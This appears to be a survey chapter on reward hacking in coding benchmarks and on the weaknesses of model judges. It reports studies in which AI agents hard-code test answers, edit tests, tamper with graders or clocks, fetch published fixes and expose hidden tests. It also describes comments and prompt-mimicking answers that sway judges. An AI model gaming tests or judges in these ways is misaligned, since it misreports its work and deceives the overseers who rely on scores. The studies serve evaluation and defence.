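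On SWE-bench Multilingual, the normal instructions used by Ludwig and colleagues neither allowed nor forbade looking up a solution, and agents with internet access attempted a shortcut in 61% to 90% of runs. When the team explicitly prohibited it, the rate fell to between 10% and 14%. By NIST's standard, copying a fix is cheating with or without a rule, but most attempts under the normal instructions look like agents using whatever was available. The attempts that continued despite the prohibition are better evidence of models ignoring an instruction. Their rate is approximate, because human reviewers agreed with the judge models less often when agents were under the stricter instructions.

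## Writing code for the tests and interfering with the grader

An agent that can't find a published fix may still pass a task without solving it. It can write code that gives the results the tests expect but doesn't work in general, which programmers call special-casing. It can also interfere with the grader by changing the test files or the software that runs them so that any code passes.

Better tests can expose special-casing, because hard-coded answers fail on new inputs. But they do little against an agent that interferes with the grader, because an agent that controls the test report can change any result to a pass.

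### Code that fits only the tests

Suppose a task asks for a function that counts the vowels in a word, and the tests try "banana", "cat" and "sky". This function passes all three:

```python
def count_vowels(word):
    answers = {"banana": 3, "cat": 1, "sky": 0}
    return answers.get(word, 0)
```

It looks up three stored answers and returns 0 for any other word, including "apple", which has two vowels.

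Real examples are usually less blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) includes a program written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that tries every possibility when the input is 3 or less and prints 0 for anything larger. According to a comment in the code, most of the large test cases probably have the answer 0.

A patch can also pass a test by removing whatever caused the failure, as GenProg's patches often did. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, describes a SWE-bench Verified task in which an internal check failed when some keys and values overlapped. The fix suggested in the issue was to remove the duplicates, but OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check instead.

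A model can special-case only the tests it can see or guess. SWE-bench hides its tests, but an issue report may include the same example that a test uses. In everyday programming, the model can usually see the tests.

### Changing what the grader reports

The simplest way to interfere with the grader is to edit a test so that it expects the wrong answer, or skip the test. SWE-bench guards against this by restoring its test files before grading. CAISI found that all five models it reviewed had edited test code on at least one task, and that none gained anything by it. OpenAI's o3 also tried and failed to make the tests run a newer copy of the program it was supposed to repair.

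An agent can also tamper with something the grader relies on. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a case from METR's evaluations in which o3 altered a clock function to mislead the scoring software.

Some submissions combine special-casing and interference. For example, a function can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison in the test succeeds without checking the answer, even though the test files are unchanged.

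### When the tests contradict the task

Special-casing is hard to tell from an ordinary mistake, so *ImpossibleBench* uses tasks that no honest solution should pass. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests for problems from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result, such as f(2) = 5 when the description implies 4. The "conflicting" version keeps the correct test and adds the wrong one, so f(2) would have to be both 4 and 5.

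Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times, with feedback on which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. Zhong and colleagues count every pass as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the conflicting version of those tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, which are short and involve a single file.

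On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests, which they did in more than 79% of their successful attempts. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each accounting for more than 14% of their cheating: they edited the tests, special-cased them, returned objects that count as equal to anything, and kept track of earlier calls so that the same input could give two different answers.

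The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the short problems. GPT-5 passed as many as 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems under looser instructions, but 1% when told to stop and explain if a test was faulty. The strict wording reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. It made less difference on SWE-bench, where it lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

METR had less success using instructions to prevent reward hacking in 2025, according to MIRI's overview of the subject, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026). METR saw reward hacking in 80% of attempts both under its original instructions and after adding a request not to cheat. The rate was 95% when it asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

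Some passes on ImpossibleBench may not be cheating. The researchers validated each altered SWE-bench test by checking that it rejected both the human fix and an empty patch, but another correct fix might still pass. In one of their examples, an astropy user wanted an error message to name a missing attribute, `random_attr`, instead of the property `prop` that had tried to read it. The conflicting test requires both names but accepts them anywhere in the message, so a helpful message that mentions both would pass.

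When the researchers hid the tests, almost no patches passed, so ordinary fixes rarely pass the altered tests by luck. A model that can read the tests might still find an honest compromise like the one for astropy. The official SWE-bench hides its tests, so ImpossibleBench's rates don't measure how much cheating inflates SWE-bench scores.

### How often it happens on ordinary tasks

*EvilGenie* tested agents on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, most of which were sound. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, most of its test cases and the script that ran them, and could edit any of these files. The researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem. They used those cases, a check for edited files and five model judges to flag suspicious solutions, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand.

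Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the description. One requires a pair of numbers that meet certain conditions. For the input 1, any positive integer paired with 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1, so an agent could hardly pass without hardcoding that answer.

| Behaviour | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
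|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded test answers, 145 clear problems | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Edited the tests before running them, 145 clear problems | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial solution that relied on patterns in the tests, 145 clear problems | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Hard-coded test answers, 9 ambiguous problems | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Nine problems are too few to give precise rates, but the contrast is large. Tests that reject correct code lower scores and also seem to push agents into special-casing. Gabor and colleagues don't count the 30 partial solutions as reward hacking, because an agent that can't solve a problem might submit one as its best effort. Most of the 30 failed the visible tests anyway.

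CAISI's review is the best evidence on SWE-bench Verified itself. CAISI had run five models on 498 of the tasks for other purposes. It used a language model to search those runs for patches that passed the tests but clearly wouldn't fix the problem, and people checked the cases it found. The review found five such patches by o4-mini and none by GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4 or DeepSeek's R1-0528.

Five tasks are worth one percentage point. Other researchers' stronger tests suggest that 11% to 20% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified are wrong, so most of the wrong patches were probably mistakes rather than cheating. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases, and it reviewed only models from 2025 or earlier.

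### Large programs with a few visible tests

SWE-bench patches are usually small, but *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to build 30 entire programs, from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to the core of an operating system (about 110,000 lines).

The agents received a written specification and tests that check one feature at a time. A hidden set of tests checks combinations of the same features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The researchers define

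reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the model, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. According to the paper's abstract, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the detailed analysis, the figure is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only one run in ten exceeds. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000 lines.

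The clearest example of special-casing was a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into computer instructions. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and produced code that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

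Codex was working inside search software that keeps the best-scoring version of a program. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software kept the table instead because it scored higher on the visible tests.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate, although it counts towards the reward hacking gap.

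A C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision, without using SpecBench's tests, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The scores differed mainly because the compiler wrongly accepted invalid programs, which make up 61 of the 299 hidden tests. A compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never rejected an invalid one would have a gap of about 20 points between its visible and hidden scores, without any gaming. The gap is therefore a good measure of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not of how often agents cheat.

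### What the graders would allow

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system built to cheat on benchmarks. It directs a coding agent to study a benchmark's software, list its flaws and write a program that scores as highly as possible without solving any tasks. The program has to run the benchmark in the normal way, using only information and actions available to a model during an evaluation.

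BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and command-line work. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task.

Many of the flaws came from trusting the agent too much. Some graders ran in the same environment as the agent's code, or relied on output that the code could change. Others left reference answers where the agent could read them, or gave it more permissions than it needed. SWE-bench restores its own test files, but a patch can add other files that affect how the tests run and what they report. BenchJack made nearly every SWE-bench task pass with only nine lines of code.

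This shows how much cheating the graders would allow but not how often models cheat, because BenchJack had instructions to look for exploits and could study the grader's code. A flaw that no model uses doesn't inflate any scores, but training can teach a model to use it.

### How passing tests becomes a lesson in cheating

Tests are a convenient reward for reinforcement learning because software can run them on huge numbers of attempts. In a common method called GRPO, a model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, usually scaled by how much the rewards vary. Training makes the behaviour in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and that in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

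Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard task. Seven are honest and fail, while one hard-codes the expected answers and passes. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, the average reward is 1/8. Subtracting that average gives the shortcut an advantage of +7/8 and each honest attempt −1/8, before any scaling, so training reinforces the shortcut and discourages the honest attempts.

If the task is easy and all eight attempts pass, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With this kind of training, the model therefore learns shortcuts mainly on tasks it can't reliably solve, and only after at least one attempt happens to use a shortcut that works.

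*hacktrace* (2026) reports seven training runs that did not penalize cheating and ended in reward hacking. By the end, the models passed the visible tests on 90% to 100% of problems but passed all the tests on only 1.7%.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team studied shortcuts its model took during training. The team had already removed later commits from the repositories and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. An automatic review still found that the model fitted its code to visible tests in 30% of attempts and tampered with the evaluation software in 8% and the tests in 4%.

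About 60% of all attempts passed, compared with 52% of those that fitted code to visible tests, 47% of those that tampered with tests and 41% of those that tampered with the evaluation software. The team concludes that its precautions reduced the reward for these behaviours.

That may be right, but models probably tamper more often when they are stuck. If honest attempts at the same tasks passed only 20% of the time, a 41% pass rate would strongly reward tampering. GRPO would reinforce it because it compares attempts at the same task, though the advantage wouldn't show in a comparison with the overall average of 60%.

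The team also compared a model trained only to pass tests with one that lost some of its reward when a monitor flagged suspicious behaviour. The monitor mostly looked for attempts to find the published fix, so the experiment is better evidence about retrieval than about special-casing, but it does show what a model can learn when every pass is rewarded. The "clean" columns leave out passes that the monitor flagged.

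| Benchmark | All passes, no penalty | Clean passes, no penalty | All passes, with penalty | Clean passes, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 36.5% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 50.7% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% | 33.4% | 50.4% | 50.3% |

On all three benchmarks, the model trained without the penalty had the higher ordinary score and the lower clean score. A buyer who saw only the ordinary scores would choose the model that relied more on shortcuts. The clean scores probably understate that model's ability, since it might have solved some of the flagged tasks without shortcuts. But its clean score fell sharply late in training, while its ordinary score stayed high.

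Other developers have seen similar behaviour. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, says that GLM-5.2 tried to game its pass/fail reward more often than the previous model, GLM-5.1. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons*, the model downloaded solutions and searched the machine for hidden evaluation files. It also looked for secret test cases and fed them into a script that produced its answer. Z.ai added a filter and a model judge to block these actions during training. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes a training run in which agents searched the repository's history for the reference fix.

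Models that learn to cheat on one kind of task may also cheat on another. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained small models in an environment that allowed cheating, then tested them on HumanEval. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reward hacking rate on HumanEval rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards. Qwen3-8B's rate was 3% after a first stage of training on example solutions and 17% after reinforcement learning. The models used different tricks on HumanEval from those they had learned in training, so they had learned something more general than a single exploit.

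OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how o3 behaved when human instructions conflicted with what the grader rewarded. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training went on.

Selecting programs by score can favour shortcuts even when the model doesn't change, as happened with the C compiler. In an earlier study, Zhao and colleagues had agents repeatedly revise code for graphics chips to make it faster. After 10 rounds, the success rate was 26.4 percentage points higher on the isolated speed test than in a full program. After 100 rounds, the difference was 57.8 points. Some of that code may have been a real improvement to a part that hardly affects the speed of the whole program.

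### Do more capable models cheat more often?

Studies disagree on whether newer or more capable models cheat more. On ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cursor found that newer models retrieved more published fixes, with GPT models as a partial exception. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. EvilGenie found no significant trend over time across all the models it tested, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

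One reason is that the studies measure different things. A weak model can have a large gap on SpecBench simply because it can't make a database's features work together. ImpossibleBench's tasks can't be passed honestly, so a model passes only if it is willing to use a shortcut and skilled enough to make it work.

In CAISI's review, different models cheated in different ways. The only model CAISI caught overfitting the tests on SWE-bench Verified was o4-mini, the smaller of two reasoning models OpenAI released in April 2025. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, the only models that succeeded by finding solutions online were o3 and GPT-5, which CAISI describes as more recent and more capable. A model has to be fairly good at using tools to find and apply a published solution, but almost any model can disable a check.

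Task difficulty also affects the comparison. Suppose model A solves 50% of a benchmark's tasks honestly and takes a shortcut on 10% of the rest, so it cheats on 5% of all tasks. Model B solves 90% honestly and takes a shortcut on 30% of the rest, so it cheats on only 3%. Model B cheats less overall, but it would cheat three times as often as model A on tasks that neither can solve honestly.

Gabor and colleagues note that the decline in cheating they saw among Anthropic's models could be because the models now cheat on harder problems than their benchmark contains. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which Rogero summarises, supports this idea, since some models that didn't cheat on its standard tasks did so on harder versions.

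Training probably matters as well as capability. Zhao and colleagues cite Thaman's finding that reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. Developers also differ in how they reward and penalise shortcuts, which could explain why the trend runs in different directions for Claude and GPT models.

There is clearer evidence that cheating becomes more sophisticated than that it becomes more common. Rogero describes how, in METR's June 2026 evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. On METR's software tasks, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

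## How accurately model judges grade code

Test results only show what a program did on particular inputs. A model judge reads the program, so it may detect that a function just looks up stored answers or that a patch has disabled an internal check. But it can also misjudge code when running that code would have quickly shown whether it was right.

### What a judge receives and returns

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge's input as the programming task, the code to assess and an instruction to act as a judge, joined into one text. In pairwise judging, where the model compares two answers, the instruction typically tells it to solve the task itself, compare both answers with its own solution and point out mistakes. The model then explains its reasoning and ends with a fixed phrase identifying the better answer, so that a script can record the verdict.

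Some model judges don't reliably give a usable verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) got one from a small code-specialized Qwen model about 99% of the time, but from a general-purpose Qwen model on only about 44% of inputs. The general-purpose model often kept writing until it reached its output limit.

Model judges decide different things in different benchmarks. FrontierCode 2.0's judges apply a rubric to a patch, while the judging agents in ViBench 2.0 and Senior SWE-Bench can also use evidence from running the software. Most research on judges' accuracy has studied models that only read the code.

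### Reading code is different from running it

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, give the example of a Python program that should count the prime numbers up to 300. The version below is written differently but has the same mistake:

```python
def is_prime(candidate):
    for divisor in range(1, int(candidate ** 0.5) + 1):
        if candidate % divisor == 0:
            return False
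    return True

print(sum(is_prime(candidate) for candidate in range(2, 301)))
```

The loop checks whether any number divides the candidate, and the function reports a prime if none does. But the loop starts at 1, which divides every number, so the function never reports a prime and the program prints 0. If the loop started at 2, the program would print the right answer, 62.

Running the program exposes the mistake at once, but a model judge has to detect it by reading code that otherwise looks like a standard prime counter. In Moon's example, the judge first rejected the program, then accepted it after the researchers added a comment saying that a code expert had generated it.

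*CodeCrash* (2025) tested how well 17 models could follow a program's logic by asking them to predict its output. Some programs contained misleading comments or false hints about the result. Changes like these lowered the models' performance by 23.2% on average, and by 13.8% when the models reasoned step by step. *CodeCrash* attributes much of the problem to models relying on the text around the code instead of working through it.

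### Choosing the program that works

CodeJudgeBench measures how often a judge picks the correct answer from a pair without running anything. Its 5,352 pairs are built from LiveCodeBench's programming contest problems. Jiang and colleagues had models write several solutions to each problem, ran the tests, and paired a solution that passed with one that failed. They did the same with attempts to repair faulty code. In a third task, the judge chooses between two test cases, one of which has the wrong expected output.

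Guessing would score 50%. The 26 judges averaged between 53% and 82%:

| Judge | New code | Repairs | Test cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-14B | 59.1% | 62.8% | 49.3% | 57.0% |
| AceCodeRM-7B | 54.0% | 45.6% | 59.2% | 52.9% |

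The top three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The other three are not, although Prometheus and AceCodeRM were trained specifically as judges. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, averaged 65.6% and beat judge-trained models almost nine times its size.

These averages combine very different results on easy and hard pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 98.9% of the easy pairs of new code but only 62.2% of the hard ones. Jiang and colleagues classed pairs as hard if strong judges often got them wrong, which partly explains the low scores on them. But these pairs made up 39% of the new-code task.

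Swapping the order of the two answers changed the judges' accuracy by up to 14 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to favour whichever answer came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. The researchers showed the judges every pair in both orders and averaged the results. A benchmark that used only one order could give a model extra wins because of where its answers appeared. In Jiang and colleagues' 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench*, all the judges were also sensitive to variable names and misleading comments.

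Choosing from a pair is easier than grading a single program, because one of the two always works. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models score each solution separately from 1 to 5, the two solutions received the same score in roughly half of the pairs. QwQ-32B scored the correct solution higher in 46% of pairs, the wrong one higher in 7%, and both the same in the rest. A benchmark that reports the percentage of tasks solved needs a separate verdict on every program, so its judge may be much less reliable than pairwise results suggest.

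### Comments that change a verdict

Moon and colleagues studied those separate verdicts. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), with one correct and one incorrect human solution to each. They removed the existing comments and asked judges whether each program was correct. Then they made six changes, one at a time, that did not affect what the programs did:

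- a comment saying that an expert wrote the code
- a comment saying that a beginner wrote it
- a comment saying "correct code"
- comments describing the wrong task
- random 24-letter variable names
- an extra function that the program never used

The label "correct code" had some of the largest effects. It raised the share of correct Python programs that Llama 3.1 70B accepted from 49.0% to 83.3%, but it also raised the share of incorrect ones accepted from 16.5% to 41.9%. Comments describing the wrong task made judges stricter. For example, GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java programs fell from 86.5% to 59.8%.

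The other changes usually mattered less. The comment about a beginner changed accuracy by an average of 5.6 points, the random names by 4.3 and the unused function by 3.1. The comment about an expert had only a small effect on most judges, despite the prime-number example. Random names usually made judges more lenient, although they make code harder for people to read. Adding more unused functions had a larger effect. With eight, Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 53% of incorrect Python programs, up from 37%.

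Take a short function that correctly identifies leap years:

```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

Suppose one copy of a simple function has the comment "correct code" and another has "returns the number of days in a year". Both copies give the same result on every test. In Moon's experiment, GPT-4o accepted an average of 84.7% of correct Python programs without a comment, 92.2% with a comment like the first and 60.5% with one like the second. A judge would probably get such a simple function right either way, but a comment could change its verdict on code that is harder to follow.

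Moon and colleagues suggest that a claim that code is correct may make a judge check its logic less carefully, while a false description may cause the judge to misinterpret what the code does. A human reviewer would also object to the false description, since it could mislead the next programmer, but the judge's task was to decide whether the code worked.

The same comments also change how often a judge accepts wrong code, so they can distort a whole benchmark. The last column below uses GPT-4o's results on Python to calculate the score of a model that solves 60% of tasks.

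| Comments | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | 65.6% |
| "Correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% | 74.9% |
| Wrong task described | 60.5% | 17.5% | 43.3% |

A weaker model that solved only half the tasks but labelled all its code as correct would score 70.6%, higher than the better model if that model's code had no comments. This could happen even if nobody had added the label to influence the judge.

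The choice of judge can affect scores even more than the comments do. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was stricter than GPT-4o, accepting 64.2% of the correct Python programs and 19.3% of the incorrect ones. It would score the better model at 46.2% without any comments, compared with 65.6% from GPT-4o.

Moon and colleagues also prompted the judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write test cases and use them to assess the code. This reduced some effects, especially those of false task descriptions. But the label "correct code" still raised the judge's acceptance of correct programs by 8.1 points (8.4 before) and of incorrect programs by 6.7 points (11.7 before). The judge's accuracy on code without any of the six changes also fell, from 71.6% to 66.8%. Only the prompt had changed, so the judge still had to predict what the code would do on each test without running it.

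### Notes in the judge's prompt

The judge's prompt can influence the verdict even if the code contains no misleading comments. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard reused CodeJudgeBench's pairs of answers and added short notes about each answer to the prompt, without changing the code. They always attached the favourable note to the first answer.

Without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chose the right solution in 61.0% of new-code pairs when that solution came first and 44.3% when it came second. With a note saying that the first answer had a confident, constructive tone and the second a hesitant one, those figures became 92.6% and 8.4%. The judge chose the first answer about nine times out of ten, whether or not it was right. When a note described the first answer as long and detailed, the judge chose it less often than it did without a note.

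Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard found smaller but still substantial effects with a GPT model, which they tested only with the right answer first. Its accuracy on new code rose from 80.0% to 89.2% when a note called that answer a refined revision of the other. The note pointed to the right answer every time, so the increase doesn't mean that the model had become a better judge. On test cases, a note saying that the first answer had rich formatting and trivia lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 61.0%.

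Few benchmark designers would tell a judge that one answer sounds more confident, but they might leave in a model's name or a statement that an agent has revised its patch. The study found that details like these can also change verdicts.

### Do judges favour their own code?

One of the notes labelled the first answer as generated by the judge's own model family. A judge that favoured its own code should have chosen that answer more often, but the GPT model's accuracy on new code barely changed, from 80.0% to 79.9%. On test cases its accuracy fell by three points, so it was slightly less likely to choose the answer labelled as its family's. The two Qwen models' accuracy on new code changed by less than three points, with no consistent sign of favouritism.

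The label alone therefore seems to have little effect. This is weak evidence against self-preference, because a judge might still favour code in its own style when the code is unlabelled. A test of this would compare the judge's own code with equally good code by other models, without labels. CodeJudgeBench can't provide this comparison, because the same model wrote both solutions in each new-code pair.

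### When the judge makes the same mistake as the author

A judge can overrate its own code even if it doesn't favour its own work, because a model that misunderstands a task when writing the solution may misunderstand it again when grading. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lianmin Zheng and colleagues, which found that a judge shown a wrong answer tends to make similar mistakes itself.

Tests written by a model can have the same problem. In the seaborn example, the faulty patch worked when a point lacked both its x and y values, but failed when only one was missing. A model that had considered only the first case could write the patch, write a test for only that case, and then approve the patch as a judge, repeating the same mistake each time.

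Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, and a judge accepts all the correct solutions and 20% of the wrong ones. The judge accepts four wrong solutions, so the model scores 84%. If the judge shares the misunderstanding behind half of the 20 wrong solutions, it accepts those ten and two of the other ten, and the score rises to 92%. With a majority vote of three judges that all share the misunderstanding, about 11 wrong solutions would still be accepted, even if the judges' other mistakes were independent.

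CodeJudgeBench offers some evidence that judges share mistakes. Seven of its nine non-reasoning judges chose the right solution in only 42% to 46% of the hard new-code pairs, when guessing should get about 50%. Jiang and colleagues had selected the hard pairs using the strongest judges, so the weaker ones apparently preferred many of the same wrong solutions. Some of the labels may also be wrong, since EvilGenie reports that some LiveCodeBench problems have tests that reject correct answers.

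It is unclear whether judges are especially bad at finding mistakes in their own code. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct solution in 72.9% of the pairs it had written and 90.5% of the pairs Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written. But the average accuracy of 12 judges fell by almost the same amount, from 79.5% on Claude's code to 62.1% on Gemini's, so Gemini's wrong solutions were probably harder to spot.

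Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be especially weak at judging its own code. It was 6 points less accurate than the average judge on that code, but only 1 to 3 points less accurate on code by the two Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 4 had no such weakness on Claude 3.7's code. Using a judge from a different developer may therefore help with some mistakes, but it won't help with those that models from several developers share.

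### Do developers agree with the judges?

Some benchmarks use model judges to assess readability or design, where there may be no single correct answer. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) compared 13 judges with choices that developers had made between two pieces of AI-written code. The researchers used about 500 choices from each of three settings: completing code in an editor, asking for help in a chat and requesting changes to existing code.

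The best judges agreed with developers on 68.1% of code completions, 67.4% of chat answers and 56.1% of edits. These figures exclude cases where a judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places, which could be very common. Based on the paper's figures, Atla Selene 1, which had the highest agreement on chat answers, gave a valid and consistent choice on about 36% of the pairs.

On a sample of 30 pairs from each setting, the majority view of human annotators matched the developer's choice 83% of the time for completions, 70% for chat and 67% for edits. With so few pairs, the chat figure has a standard error of about 8 points, which is too large to show that people did better than the best model judge. But the judges' figures are somewhat inflated, since they exclude pairs on which a judge's verdict changed, and those were probably the difficult ones.

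Mittal and colleagues also examined possible reasons for the disagreements. In chat, judges gave more weight than developers to explanations of the code, and less to details specific to the developer's problem. In completions, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code worked, and less to whether it was clear. For one function that analysed stock prices, the developer chose a version that set the first day's value explicitly, while five of eight judges chose a shorter version without that line.

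Giving priority to working code is reasonable if a benchmark is meant to measure correctness, but it is more of a problem if the benchmark claims to measure which code developers would want to use. The explanation is tentative because a language model rated how well each answer met criteria such as clarity.

### What judges can see that tests can't

Reading the code is the obvious way to catch some kinds of cheating. A judge could see that the vowel counter never counted a vowel, or that Codex's "compiler" contained a table of expected outputs. CAISI and EvilGenie both used language models to flag suspicious solutions for human review.

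Judges can also accept solutions that a strict test would reject. If a user wants a diagram to show type hints, a judge can check whether the code does that, even if the new function isn't called `get_annotation`, the name the test expects.

Aggarwal and Hu's work suggests that recent models can be good at this kind of reading. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol together caught most of the overly strict tests in the validation set and rarely flagged sound tasks. The models were assessing tests rather than looking for bugs in programs, but both jobs require comparing code with what a user wanted.

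Tests aren't always better than model judges at rejecting wrong code. GPT-4o accepted 37% of the incorrect Python programs in Moon's study. By SWE-ABS's measure, the tests in SWE-bench Verified accepted about 39% of Claude 4.5 Opus's wrong solutions, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Judges and tests will often miss different mistakes. Comments in the code can sway a judge but can't change a test result, and a judge can consider inputs that the test's author didn't think of.

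Judges have also improved quickly. On CodeJudgeBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 54.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 82.1%. Most of the judges in these studies date from 2024 or 2025, so today's best models would probably do better on the same programs. But they would also be grading code by stronger models, and CodeJudgeBench's judges were least accurate on code by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest judge in the study.

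## How answers are shaped to win over a model judge

If a judge gives extra credit for confident explanations and every model gives them about equally often, all the scores rise together and the ranking barely changes. The bias matters more once people use the judge to choose between answers or to train a model, because both uses favour whatever raises the score.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum:

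judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The bias term covers features that raise the score without improving the answer, such as extra length or a claim that it is correct. Reward hacking happens when training increases the bias term instead of the quality.

In this example with invented numbers, a model's code works half the time. One answer in five includes a confident explanation, whether or not the code works. The judge gives working code 6 points and broken code 4, adds 3 points for the explanation, and accepts any answer that scores at least 6. The model writes four independent answers to each task and submits the one with the highest score.

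| | Single answer | Judge's favourite of four |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts it | 60% | 97% |
| Code works | 50% | 73% |
| Includes the explanation | 20% | 59% |

Choosing the answer the judge scores highest raises the true pass rate by 23 points, but it raises the acceptance rate by 37. Broken code with an explanation scores 7, more than working code without one. A judge that ignored explanations would have found working code on 94% of the tasks. Training the model on the highest-scoring answers would have a larger effect, because the model would write more explanations.

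Random grading mistakes do much less damage, since a model can't learn to cause them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic graders used in training, describes an experiment that reversed the reward on 40% of maths questions. The model still scored 72.02% on a test, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. In another experiment, the grader accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The model's true pass rate on arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader.

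### Constant answers on chatbot leaderboards

The two clearest demonstrations come from general evaluations, not coding benchmarks. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested "null models", programs that return the same text for every question, on three chatbot benchmarks. One of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, uses a version of GPT-4 to compare each answer with a reference model's answer to the same instruction.

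Constant answers that praised themselves or asked for a high rating won less than 1% of the comparisons. The researchers then wrote a constant answer that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge treated part of the submission as the comparison it was supposed to make. This answer won 76.8% after the benchmark's adjustment for length. Using an automatic search to find extra text to put in front of it raised the figure to 86.5%. The best verified score for a real model was 57.5%.

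The search used public instructions from outside the benchmark, so keeping the benchmark's questions secret would not have prevented the attack. Keeping the wording of the judge's prompt secret didn't help much either. With a Llama 3 judge, answers optimised against reworded prompts still won 92.1% of comparisons under the original prompt. A filter for unnatural text also failed to catch the answer that scored 76.8%.

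Anyone who read these submissions would have rejected them at once. The study shows how much a judge's score can differ from the quality of the answers when someone sets out to raise the score, but it doesn't show that any developer had done so.

### Near-empty answers to maths questions

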